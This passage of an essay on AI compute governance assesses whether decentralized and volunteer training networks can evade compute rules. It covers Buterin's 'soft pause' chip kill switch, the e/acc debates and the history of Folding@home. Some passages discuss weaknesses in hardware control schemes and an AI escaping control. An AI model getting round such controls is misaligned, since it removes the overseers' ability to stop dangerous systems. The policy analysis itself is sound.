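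Epoch AI itself draws a narrower conclusion that is hard to dispute. Decentralized projects put a lower limit on the size of model that regulators can control by watching large datacenters. Below that size, regulators would need other tools, such as controls on chips or on how people use models. The limit will rise as networks grow. A rule that covers only models above the limit isn't futile, but it can't prevent every harm from smaller models.

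How useful the delay is depends on what people do with it. Kryś and colleagues support calls for more research on making society resilient to powerful AI. Several extra years would help if governments used them to strengthen defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, but otherwise the rules would only postpone the same danger. Kryś and colleagues also suggest judging decentralized AI by marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what other available technology already allows. Open-weight models from companies make any delay less useful, because a person who can download a strong model doesn't need a network to train one.

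### The same figures on both sides

Almost everyone in this dispute cites Epoch AI's study. The German crypto site BTC-ECHO reported in January 2026 that decentralized runs were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier models, and called the reality more sobering than talk of a race to catch up suggests. It still argued that the growth rates were a long-term reason to buy Bittensor's token, TAO, and wrote that anyone who believes in the race will find an excellent opportunity there. An investor can reasonably bet on an unlikely outcome if the payoff is large enough, but a government would need much better evidence before giving up on regulation.

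Supporters of regulation see the same growth rates as a warning. If networks grow 20-fold a year, governments have only a few years to register hardware and improve monitoring before the networks reach the sizes that laws cover. While the networks remain far below those sizes, both sides have a reason to relax, since regulators can say that their rules will work for now and decentralists can say that their models are too weak to need regulating.

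The study shows that the futility argument was false about frontier training in 2025 but might become true of smaller runs within a few years. It can't settle whether compute rules are a good idea, because that also depends on how dangerous those smaller runs would be. People who think they could be catastrophic will want stricter rules soon, while people who think they are harmless don't need the futility argument, since they see nothing to prevent.

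### Can the futility and capture arguments both be true?

Decentralists often pair the futility argument with the argument that concentrated compute invites capture, but the two seem to contradict each other. The capture argument assumes that only a few companies and governments can gather enough compute to train the best models, while the futility argument assumes that scattered people can gather enough to make rules on those companies pointless. If decentralized networks stay far behind, compute rules can work and power remains concentrated. If they catch up, the rules fail, but power also becomes less concentrated without anyone having to abolish the rules.

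Far more compute exists outside the leading labs than decentralized networks can obtain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Google and Meta held a large part of the rest, and they have no obvious reason to lend it to a project meant to weaken them.

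One way to combine the arguments is to say that concentration is the problem now and the networks will overcome it later. On this view, compute rules are harmful today because they could stop the networks from growing before they become useful. That is a coherent objection, especially to a treaty that would restrict research on distributed training, but it assumes that the rules would work, which contradicts the claim that they are futile.

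A rule could, however, fail to stop dangerous projects and still help large companies. Developers working in secret would ignore it, while small developers who obeyed it would have to pay for lawyers and inspections that Google could easily afford. Mueller's complaint that proposals are infeasible, dangerously centralizing or both would apply to such a rule. A threshold far above the compute small developers use wouldn't give large companies this advantage, but the treaty's low limits and approval of individual runs might.

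The argument that compute rules are futile fits better with the argument about concentrated power if dangerous ability and commercial power depend on different things. Whether a model can help someone design a pathogen depends on its absolute ability, while a company's power depends on how far ahead of everyone else it is. Networks three years behind the leading labs might then be able to train dangerous models while the labs kept most of the customers and influence. Compute rules would fail to prevent the harm, and power would remain concentrated. This position is consistent, but it requires decentralists to accept that their own networks could produce dangerous models that nobody can stop. Many people would take that as a reason to restrict the networks sooner.

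The view of decentralized training held by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, avoids the contradiction. In *Import AI 439*, Clark (2026) calls it "a political technology" that will change the politics of compute at the frontier. He counts about five companies, perhaps ten in the coming years, that can gather enough compute to train a competitive model in any six-month period. He thinks universities, governments and independent groups could join them by pooling their machines. He doesn't expect decentralized runs ever to use more compute than centralized ones, but he thinks their political effects will grow as the gap narrows.

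When Prime Intellect began INTELLECT-2 in 2025, Clark wrote in *Import AI 409* that a lot of AI policy assumes very few organizations will train powerful systems, and that "loose federations" pooling their compute could upset this assumption. He also predicted a decentralized run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and Covenant AI was training its 72-billion-parameter model by then. When that model came out, Clark was impressed by its training method but described its abilities as having vague utility in *ImportAI 449*. He estimated that its training used about 160 chips at a time, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a modern frontier model.

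Clark's employer competes with open models and supports compute thresholds, so he has little commercial reason to exaggerate what decentralized training can do. TAO Daily used his comments to promote Bittensor, emphasizing his enthusiasm much more than his doubts. Clark's political claim doesn't depend on anyone evading the rules. A group of universities that pooled its chips would have known members, legal departments and probably public funding, and it could report a large training run as easily as a company can. Such a group would spread the power to train models without making compute rules harder to enforce.

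Clark can imagine a market in which models from decentralized training run on people's own devices, while the cloud mostly runs proprietary models trained with huge amounts of compute. Decentralized training would then give people an alternative for everyday uses, and the leading companies would remain large, visible and within reach of regulators.

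## Disagreements over AI risk among decentralization advocates

People who want many groups to be able to train AI disagree widely about how dangerous it is. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, wants the world to be able to switch off most of its AI chips in an emergency. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the AI hardware startup Extropic, thinks building faster is safer. Both present their programmes as ways to stop a few companies or governments from controlling AI.

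### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin (2023) set out his position in *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. A month earlier, the investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto for faster technological progress through markets. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology has improved life enormously. Even the world wars were only dips in the past century's long rise in life expectancy, so he thinks delaying progress by a decade would do great harm.

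Buterin disagreed with Andreessen about the direction technology should take. Some technologies protect people from the dangers of others, and Buterin doubts that companies seeking profit will develop enough of them on their own. He calls his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized or differential, the last meaning that some technologies should be sped up more than others. He wants faster work on physical protection such as resilient infrastructure, on biological defences such as air filtration and vaccines, on computer security, and on tools that help people judge what is true.

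Buterin favours defence for political as well as practical reasons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, he said island powers tended to become open and democratic, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. He wants technology to make the world more like places with mountains and rivers, where people can defend themselves without first submitting to a strong ruler.

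Buterin fears concentrated power as much as other decentralists do. According to Unchained, a crypto news outlet, he complained that both sides of the AI debate had too many plans that would give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He also asked his followers whether they would rather let one party monopolize a technology too dangerous for general release or delay it for ten years. He ran the poll on three platforms with three different candidates for the monopoly, and large majorities always chose the delay. His followers don't represent the public, but the result shows that not everyone close to crypto wants technology to move as fast as possible.

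In the 80,000 Hours interview he also explained why AI could concentrate power more than earlier technologies did. If every AI developer grows exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays ahead by the same multiple, but if growth speeds up as a developer's AI improves, the lead widens. For example, if each developer's growth rate is proportional to its current ability and one starts 10% ahead, the leader will be 11 times as capable as the follower by the time the follower has grown tenfold. The worst case is a single discovery that immediately puts whoever makes it far ahead.

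This is a strong argument against letting one company race ahead in secret. It also hurts the prospects of decentralized training, because a network that starts with a thousand times less compute would fall further behind under the same conditions.

Critics of d/acc object that defence often comes too late. Smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, which Buterin uses as examples, took years to fix after people noticed them, but a superintelligent AI that escaped control might leave no time for a second attempt. Buterin accepts much of this, and his 2023 essay argues that AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and deserves unusual care.

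### The soft pause

By January 2025 Buterin thought defence might not be enough. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considered the possibility that superintelligence would arrive within about five years. Bitcoinist, a crypto news site, quoted his conclusion that people who want to avoid an irreversible disaster "can't just accelerate the good" and must also be able to slow down what is dangerous.

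His first proposal was legal liability, under which an AI's users, the companies that offer it and its developers could all have to pay for the harm it does. Liability needs no new agency or list of approved models, which suits someone who distrusts central control. But a court would struggle to divide the damages among hundreds of strangers who had trained a model together.

Buterin offered a second proposal in case the world needed something stronger. He called it a "soft pause", and it would work as follows:

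1. It would cover AI hardware on an industrial scale and leave out laptops, phones and other consumer devices.
2. Owners would register the hardware, and inspectors would verify its location. Governments could run a basic pause with this information alone, by ordering the registered sites to shut down.
3. In the more advanced version, manufacturers would build a security chip into new industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if the chip received a fresh authorization every week.
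4. Three major international bodies would all have to sign each authorization, and at least one of them would have no military ties.
5. In an emergency the bodies would withhold their signatures, cutting the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The three bodies would sign an authorization that covers all devices at once and doesn't identify any particular machine. Buterin adds that the chips could require proof that the signatures were on a public blockchain. The bodies then couldn't quietly send a signature to a favoured army or company, because every other chip could use the published copy.

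Under Buterin's scheme, nobody could therefore authorize one machine without authorizing all of them. A government that closes datacenters by decree can exempt its own military, and Buterin thinks such exemptions would be likely. The order against Claude Fable 5 shows why an all-or-nothing pause might appeal to decentralists. The Commerce Department singled out one company and one group of users, whereas the three bodies could only stop everyone, including their own governments' datacenters.

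Because the scheme requires all three signatures, any one body could stop nearly every AI datacenter by refusing to sign. A hacker or hostile state could do the same by disabling one body's systems, whereas breaking a pause would require all three secret keys. Nvidia's warning that kill switches are vulnerabilities applies fully to Buterin's proposal, although his switch would at least be public and under no single government.

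Timing is another difficulty, because the security chips would go into new hardware and existing machines would run without them until their owners replaced them. By the estimate Ansari cites for on-chip controls, a working switch would be ready between mid-2030 and early 2033, even if work had started when Buterin published his essay. That is too late if superintelligence arrives in five years, though registration and location checks could start sooner.

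### What a pause would do to decentralized networks

Buterin exempts consumer hardware because he doesn't want spy chips in people's laptops. He also thinks a 90–99% cut would be enough, since an AI with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute would be much easier to contain. The exemption would make some decentralized networks relatively stronger. If the big companies' runs shrank in proportion to the world's compute, a thousandfold gap between them and a network of home GPUs would narrow to between tenfold and a hundredfold.

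This would help only networks that run on home machines. Pluralis's runs on consumer-grade GPUs could continue, but the datacenter chips behind Covenant-72B would probably stop along with everyone else's. Over a pause of a year or two, decentralized training on home computers could become a more serious way around the restriction than it is today. For Buterin's proposal to work, these networks would have to progress slowly or be tolerated.

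Critics also doubted that governments would agree to the proposal. Coinlive, a crypto news site, reported that one user called it "naive", arguing that cutting the world's compute this far would need military enforcement that "clearly won't happen". Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but answered that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult to some extent.

That reply shows only that the alternatives are also hard. The design offers a better answer, since officials would enforce it mostly at the few factories that make advanced chips and would not need to raid thousands of datacenters. But a country that could make its own chips could leave out the switch. The United States and China would both have to agree, and if one later cheated, the others would face the same question about force that the user raised. Scher and colleagues' treaty has the same problem and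 would demand much more of its members, because it would ban large training runs permanently, while Buterin would keep the switch for an emergency.

Buterin returned to the subject in December 2025 in reply to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for a moratorium on building AI datacenters. A moratorium would stop new datacenters but let the owners of existing ones train whatever they liked. A soft pause would allow construction if the new hardware could be stopped. The moratorium would start costing the industry money immediately and might appeal more to people worried about electricity bills or jobs, but it would give nobody a way to respond if a running system became dangerous.

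In February 2026 Buterin applied the same thinking to his own industry. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) quotes a post in which he said that Ethereum should help choose a good direction for AI "rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration". He wanted three things, none of which requires a network to train a frontier model: tools for using models privately and on people's own machines, cryptographic checks on how models behave, and a way for AI agents to pay each other and put down deposits that they lose if they cheat.

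### Effective accelerationism

Verdon, a physicist who used to work at Google, became known online as Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos's name. He is the best-known advocate of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which holds that people should speed up technological progress and that no central authority should steer it. Its founders borrowed from physics the idea that matter tends to organize itself into forms that capture and use more energy. They see life and civilization as examples, and consider attempts to hold back growth futile and harmful.

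Buterin and Verdon debated in a16z crypto's March podcast *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of a16z crypto, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, also took part. The parent firm, a16z, rereleased the debate in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, an article from the crypto site Coincu, Verdon argued that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than rules can concentrate it, and that slowing down to build safeguards could let less scrupulous developers pull ahead. The article also lists objections that it associates with e/acc more widely: blockchains don't change who owns the chips, votes on a blockchain can take weeks while AI changes monthly, and a rich company could buy enough tokens to control the vote. The last objection is a problem for the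 whole crypto side of decentralized AI, including people who agree with Verdon about speed.

Recent history supports only part of Verdon's claim, because AI abilities have spread quickly through open models but control of the hardware has not. Jack Clark counts about five companies able to train a competitive model, and they reached that position during years of very fast progress with few legal limits. Competition between them gives users more choice but no say over training.

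Coinlive reports that Buterin said in the debate he would feel safer if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, took eight years to arrive rather than four. He said a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay would be unacceptable. He also doubted whether humanity could choose the slower path.

A rough calculation shows how much the case for delaying AGI depends on the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a four-year delay would result in 240 million deaths, or about 3% of the people alive today. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than three percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks four more years of work would remove a third of it should accept the delay, while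 someone who puts the risk at 1% should reject it. The calculation leaves out future generations, whose loss would make extinction far worse, and it exaggerates the benefits of AGI, so it probably understates the case for waiting.

Verdon does not reject regulation permanently. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes his earlier argument with Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company. Verdon agreed with Leahy that people must improve their institutions, but said it was "far too early". Leahy asked how anyone would know when the time had come. Buterin's switch is one answer, because governments could build it before they agreed on when to use it.

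Lazzarin argued against a pause in the interview *The Case Against an AI Pause*. Andreessen, who co-founded the firm that employs Lazzarin, went further in his 2023 manifesto, writing that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". Buterin also writes in his essays that delay would lead to deaths, so the disagreement is over whether a short delay would improve safety enough to be worth it. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies and tokens, and Verdon sells AI hardware, so both have a financial reason to oppose a pause.

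### Other positions within the movement

Erik Voorhees, the founder of Venice, worries most about the state. When he compares Venice with the separation of church and state, he implies that governments should not decide what people may ask a machine. He could hardly accept a chip that needs weekly permission from international officials, even if those officials could not single anyone out. Buterin finds such a power tolerable because of the all-or-nothing rule, but the rule would do little to reassure someone who thinks the power should not exist.

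Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, wants to build it and expects it to go well if many people share control. He founded SingularityNET, a blockchain marketplace for AI services, and once directed research at the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Goertzel disputes the institute's leaders' view that superintelligence would very likely kill everyone. He argues that a mind's values develop along with its intelligence, so how people build and use an AGI will shape its values.

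If Goertzel is right, decentralization is a safety measure, because a system that serves many people would learn from all of them. But his argument rests on a theory of how minds develop that nobody has tested on a superintelligent AI. Goertzel has also had to revise his expectations about current models. He told the news agency AFP in 2023 that labs did not need to pause, because language models could not do the multi-stage reasoning that general intelligence requires. By November 2026 AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

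Alexander Long of Pluralis also thinks decentralization lowers the overall risk, although he takes the No-Off Problem seriously. Prime Intellect's founders have mostly warned about concentration, and their company now wants to build the superintelligence that Scher and colleagues hope to prevent. Yet the two sides have social ties. Buterin thanked both Vincent Weisser, who later co-founded Prime Intellect, and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for comments on his 2023 essay.

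Crypto fortunes have funded both AI safety work and decentralized AI. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, Shiba Inu coin worth about $665 million on paper. Shiba Inu is a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him much of the supply unasked. Two years later the institute organized an open letter calling on labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Buterin's earlier gift isn't evidence that he supported this particular pause. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX, also funded AI safety groups in 2022, before the exchange collapsed and a jury convicted him of fraud.

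### Racing in order to be safe

In November 2026 Buterin turned his attention to people who take AI risk as seriously as he does. The blogger Scott Alexander had criticized a strategy he called SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", in which employees who think their company is building something that could destroy the world resign and say so in public. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, but in case nobody can arrange one, he wants to keep open a "Plan C", in which the more careful companies build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe.

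Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that Plan C amounts to a nationalist race for dominance, though its supporters have better intentions. He argued that in both cases the people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to get there before the bad guys. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his argument that several labs could follow the same plan at once, each seeing the others' speed as a threat even if they all claimed to be protecting the public.

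A serious argument for Alexander's position is that if careful people leave the leading labs and the race goes on, less careful people will run it. Buterin's answer depends on whether leaving, together with public warnings, can change the race. He also considers courses other than SURA honourable, and suggests that worried employees move to purely beneficial work or leave the field.

Buterin distinguishes two expectations about the next few years. People who expect AI to be as important as the industrial revolution naturally want everyone to share it, while those who think superintelligence could destroy the world within three years want to stop its development. Many decentralists hold the first view and most supporters of compute governance worry about something closer to the second, which explains why the two sides often fail to address each other's concerns. Buterin gives weight to both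 views and says he has only medium confidence in his conclusions.

He therefore proposes both sharing and checks. One of his ideas is a "transparent sandbox", in which several countries would each hold part of a model's weights so that no one organization had them all. Any of these countries could presumably stop the model by withholding its part. Pluralis also splits its models, but its network keeps several copies of each piece so that it can keep running when some machines leave.

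### Whether open models help attackers or defenders more

Buterin also sympathizes with companies that publish their weights. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he argues open models weaken the advantage of closed labs and give more people defensive tools. A soft pause could still limit what published models do, because running many copies requires industrial chips. It would do little to stop someone from designing a pathogen, which might take only a few chips.

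Open models could make software safer while making pandemics more likely. In computer security, a defender who finds a flaw can send the repair to millions of machines, and Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to investigate an attack on its servers. In biology, an attacker has to succeed only once, while vaccines take months to make and longer to distribute.

Buterin's d/acc programme relies on installing biological defences before AI models become good enough to defeat people who lack them. Cleaner indoor air would slow a new virus regardless of who designed it, and installing the equipment requires no control over AI. But fitting out the world's buildings would take years, and a pause of one or two years would cover only part of the work. Verdon, who advocates e/acc, expects faster progress to supply defences along with threats. If defences arrive even a few years after the threats,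 d/acc gives a reason to hold back some open models that e/acc does not.

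## What volunteer computing projects show about donated hardware

Whether decentralized networks become powerful enough to justify Buterin's caution or Verdon's confidence depends partly on how much hardware people will lend them. Scientists and hobbyists have asked the public to lend hardware since the mid-1990s, an arrangement called volunteer computing. A volunteer installs a program that fetches work from a server, does it while the computer would otherwise be idle, and sends back the result. Volunteers earn no money and pay for their own electricity.

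### Four projects and their servers

| Project | Work | Dates | Participants | Peak output | Who ran the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distributed.net | Trying encryption keys | Since 1997 | About 331,000 in one search | About 270 billion keys a second | The distributed.net organization |
| SETI@home | Searching radio recordings | 1999–2020 | Over 5 million | More than the largest supercomputer of its time | University of California, Berkeley |
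| Folding@home | Simulating proteins | Since October 2000 | Over a million devices in 2020 | 1.0–2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second | Stanford, later two other universities |
| Leela Zero | Playing Go | October 2017–February 2021 | Usually over 500 machines connected | Over 10 million games in total | Its developer, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, and helpers |

distributed.net grew out of the 1990s dispute over encryption. Its volunteers showed how weak short keys were by trying every possible one, and in October 1997 they found a 56-bit key after 250 days. A 64-bit key took them until July 2002. The server gave each computer its own block of keys. Anyone can check a correct key at once, but a cheat could falsely report that a block contained no key, so the organizers kept part of the software secret to make false reports harder. They have been searching for a 72-bit key since December 2002. StefanR5R (2025),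 in *Weekly DC Stats*, still listed a hobbyist team's ranking in that search in August 2025. At the peak speed of the 64-bit search, trying every 72-bit key would take about 550 years.

SETI@home searched recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. According to Gensyn's *GPT@home*, the organizers cut the recordings into batches that each computer could search alone, and some participants cheated even though no money was at stake. The organizers guarded against this by sending the same batch to more than one computer and comparing the answers. SETI@home's figure of over 5 million participants probably counts everyone who ever signed up. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) reports that in March 2020 BOINC, the Berkeley software that ran SETI@home and many other projects, had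 about 790,000 active computers across all its projects.

Vijay Pande's laboratory at Stanford launched Folding@home to study how proteins fold into their working shapes. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) reports that more than 40,000 people contributed 10,000 years of processor time in about twelve months. That equals 10,000 processors running nonstop, so if each person contributed one processor, it worked for the project about a quarter of the time.

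All four projects used widely distributed hardware but kept control in one place. *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* (2021) describes Folding@home as having "a central control instance", which hands out work and collects the results. SETI@home ended when Berkeley stopped sending out batches, and Leela Zero's training ended when its organizers switched off the server.

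### Why the work suited volunteers

Protein folding is harder to divide among computers than a search through encryption keys or radio recordings, which splits into independent pieces. A simulation moves every atom forward in tiny time steps, and each step depends on the one before, so a thousand computers can't each simulate a thousandth of the total time.

Pande's laboratory found a way around this, which Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023), in *Folding@home*, explain. The simplest proteins go from unfolded to folded in one rare jump, and the chance of a jump in the next moment doesn't depend on how long the protein has already waited. The chance that a simulation of length t includes a jump is therefore:

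chance of folding = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

If a protein takes 10 microseconds to fold on average, a simulation of 0.1 microseconds has about a 1% chance of capturing the folding. A thousand volunteers who each run one such simulation should see about ten folding events, as many as a single simulation of 100 microseconds would, and their computers don't need to communicate with each other.

The shortcut fails for proteins that pass through several intermediate shapes, because a short simulation rarely gets past the first one. The researchers then developed statistical methods for combining many short simulations into a map of the whole process, adapting their method to the computers they could borrow. Developers of low-communication training are trying to adapt language model training in the same way.

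*SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports that a volunteer's machine contacted the server only at the start and end of a piece of work, which took from tens of minutes to a few days. If a volunteer switched the machine off and missed the deadline, the server gave the work to someone else.

### Leela Zero

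Leela Zero came closest to modern AI training. Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, wanted a public equivalent of AlphaGo Zero, the program with which Google DeepMind had taught a neural network to play Go without any human games. DeepMind had not released its network, so Pascutto rebuilt the method from its paper and asked volunteers for the compute. The project ran as a loop:

1. The server sent volunteers the current network.
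2. Each volunteer's machine played games of Go against itself, running the network many times before each move to look ahead.
3. The machine sent the finished games to the server.
4. The organizers trained a new network on the games in one place.
5. Volunteers' machines played the new network against the old one, and the server adopted it if it won clearly enough.

Playing the games took far more computing than training the network on them. When DeepMind trained AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess, it used 5,000 chips to play games and 64 newer ones to train the network. A finished game is also a small file that is still useful if it arrives a few hours late. Volunteers could therefore do most of the computing over ordinary connections, while the organizers trained the network, which needed fast links.

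By the end, Leela Zero's network had 47 million parameters and the program was among the strongest open Go players. Its website now directs visitors to KataGo, another Go program. Volunteers still help to train KataGo, although its developer trained the first version on his employer's machines.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used nearly the same division of labour. Scattered machines wrote attempts at problems, and Epoch AI reports that they used four times as much compute as the machines that trained the model. But INTELLECT-2 began with QwQ-32B, a model Alibaba had already trained. Leela Zero could start from random play because the rules of Go determine who won. A language model must first learn language from text, and Leela Zero's method gives volunteers no way to do that pretraining.

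### Pretraining with volunteers

Pretraining, by contrast, requires the machines to keep exchanging updates. Volunteers can train many small, separate models without exchanging updates, as they did in MLC@Home, but this doesn't produce one large model.

Diskin and colleagues used the Hivemind library to test whether volunteers could pretrain a model together. They chose Bengali because it has more than 230 million native speakers but few language models, and recruited 30 Bengali speakers and 10 others. Each device processed text at its own pace until the group had finished a batch of 4,096 passages, and then the devices averaged their gradients. The volunteers used 91 devices over eight days, with 15 to 35 usually active at once, and the organizers added 16 rented cloud GPUs. Training was 1.8 times as fast as on eight V100s, datacenter GPUs from 2017.

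The resulting model, sahajBERT, classified 92.0% of Bengali news articles correctly, compared with 90.1% for XLM-R, a multilingual model that Facebook had trained on 500 datacenter GPUs. XLM-R was slightly better at recognizing names.

These results depended on a very small model. sahajBERT has 17 million parameters because it uses the same parameters in every layer. At 32 bits per parameter, its gradient is 68 megabytes, which a home connection uploading 60 megabits a second can send in about nine seconds. The same connection would take almost eleven hours to send the gradient of a model the size of Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters.

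Fourteen volunteers then trained a larger version, the 72.5-million-parameter sahajBERT-XL, in 22 days. Eight V100s would have needed three months or more. The team saved time by starting from a partly trained copy of the smaller model.

Supporters of decentralized training cite this run more often than any other, and both Long and the Pluralis paper *Unextractable Protocol Models* describe it as running on consumer hardware. But the volunteers used GPUs and Google's TPU chips that cloud companies offered for free. They donated their time and their free allowances, while the companies supplied the chips and electricity. The run shows that a changing group of unreliable machines can train one model, but it provides little evidence of how much hardware people will donate.

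It was also small. Eight V100s at peak speed for 90 days would perform about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, a sixtieth of the amount used to train Covenant-72B.

### From Folding@home's peak to a training run

The best evidence of how much hardware people will donate comes from the spring of 2020, when Folding@home began simulating the proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19. Zimmerman and colleagues report that it grew from about 30,000 devices to over a million in less than three months. The project's reported speed peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Epoch AI multiplies this by 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, to estimate the largest model that a volunteer network could train:

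2.43 × 10^18 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about as much compute as companies used for GPT-4 and Llama 3, and twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But it overestimates what those volunteers could have contributed to training.

Long gives the same peak as 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. He doesn't explain the difference, but Folding@home published two counts, and his figure almost exactly matches the lower one. Folding@home's *FLOPS* explains that the "native" count covers the operations a GPU performs, while the "x86" count estimates how many an ordinary processor would need for the same simulation. An exponential, for example, is one operation in the native count and 20 in the x86 count. Most of the work is addition and multiplication, so the totals differ by a factor of about two. A table from 25 March 2020, reproduced in Shilov (2020), *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, showed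 768 × 10^15 native and 1,555 × 10^15 x86. Two weeks later, in the forum thread *New Stats Update 4/8/20* (TomJohnson, 2020), one user celebrated reaching 2.36 × 10^18 and another replied that it was really 1.18 × 10^18. AI training also consists mainly of additions and multiplications, so the native count is the right one to use, which halves Epoch AI's estimate.

Both counts included any device that had returned work in the previous 50 days, even if its owner had since switched it off. The totals depended heavily on the method of counting. According to a forum post in *F@H OS Stats*, the reported total rose tenfold overnight, from 47 × 10^15 to 474 × 10^15, when the project changed the format of its statistics page. Zimmerman and colleagues counted only devices active within three days, assumed that each was slower than a card from before 2015, and estimated 1.01 × 10^18. Their estimate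 is deliberately low, but its three-day window is much closer to what a training run would need.

The surge also didn't last. No source gives a full month-by-month record, so the table uses an assumed decline in which speed halved every 30 days after the peak. The average over 100 days is then 39% of the peak. The last row applies Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for training across 10,000 nodes.

| Assumption added | Compute over 100 days |
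|---|---|
| Epoch AI's calculation | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Native count | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Only devices active within three days | 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Speed halves every 30 days | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Sixfold loss from training on many nodes | Worth 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP in one datacenter |

Epoch AI estimates that decentralized training runs could grow at least 50-fold, and it bases the low end of that range on Folding@home. By the table's fourth row, they could grow only about sevenfold beyond Covenant-72B. Folding@home was the largest volunteer effort in history, but after the loss from using many nodes, it would have supplied little more effective compute than the 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP used for Covenant-72B, which had at most twenty participants at a time.

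Limited memory would have reduced the total further. It was a bigger problem than the ordinary processors, which supplied only about 7% of the speed, judging by Shilov's table. A typical gaming card of the time had 4 to 8 gigabytes, and standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, so an 8-gigabyte card can hold a model of about 500 million parameters. A larger model would have to be split between cards. Pluralis does this, but Pluralis-8B still required cards with 24 gigabytes.

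Older gaming cards also gain little or nothing from the low-precision arithmetic that makes datacenter chips so fast at training. Long compares Folding@home's peak with the 350 × 10^18 FLOP per second of the H100s that Meta planned to own, a gap of almost 300-fold. He uses low precision for the H100s and full precision for the volunteers. This is a fair comparison for training, which doesn't need full precision, though at full precision the gap would be only about 20-fold.

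Better hardware could make a new surge much more useful. The average GPU on Folding@home in March 2020 contributed about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per second. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022 with 24 gigabytes of memory, can reach about 50 times that. Few people own such cards, though, and the leading companies' hardware has improved too.

### Why people gave and why they stopped

Voelz and colleagues describe two main groups of Folding@home volunteers. Some were curious about the science or had a personal connection to a disease the project studied. Others were gamers and computer enthusiasts who enjoyed the technical challenge and competed for points. Zimmerman and colleagues think many people joined in 2020 because the pandemic made them feel helpless and they wanted something to do. At first the project had more volunteers than it could use, and TechPowerUp's *Folding@Home Surpasses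 2.4 Exaflops* (2020) reported that researchers were "scrambling to create more simulations".

Most of these people soon left. By October 2025 Folding@home's native speed was about 13 × 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly 1% of the 2020 peak. In an undated thread, *How many people are really contributing to F@H?*, a moderator put the number of active users at around 6,500.

Users on the project's forum mostly blame the cost of electricity for donors leaving. One commenter in *Increasing not just number of donors, but also ACTIVE donors* wrote, "Saving the world sounds great until you get the electric bill." Another, in *Historical TFLOPS stats*, said that enthusiasm lasted for the first month of the pandemic and that people left when the bills arrived. These commenters stayed, so their opinions may not reflect why others left. Even an efficient card drawing 95 watts uses about 830 kilowatt-hours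 if it runs all year, which costs around $140 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Convenience also matters. From 2007, Sony let PlayStation 3 owners contribute to Folding@home with little effort. PC Gamer's *Folding@home is now 15 times faster than any current supercomputer* links part of the project's later decline to the end of that support in 2012. By the start of 2020, about 30,000 contributors remained.

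Long concludes that voluntary contributions alone cannot match the big companies' datacenters, and Gensyn also thinks relying on donations limits a project's scale. Pluralis and Gensyn are building paid networks, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but Folding@home's history supports it.

A volunteer training run would also need a cause people care about. Diskin and colleagues call recruitment an open question and say organizers must consider why a community would want a particular model. The Bengali speakers who volunteered for their project had a clear reason to help, because companies had neglected their language. Someone who wants a general English-language model can already download a better one than volunteers are likely to produce. Donated hardware therefore looks most promising for small models that no company has made.

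## Whether GPU marketplaces can gather compute for large training runs

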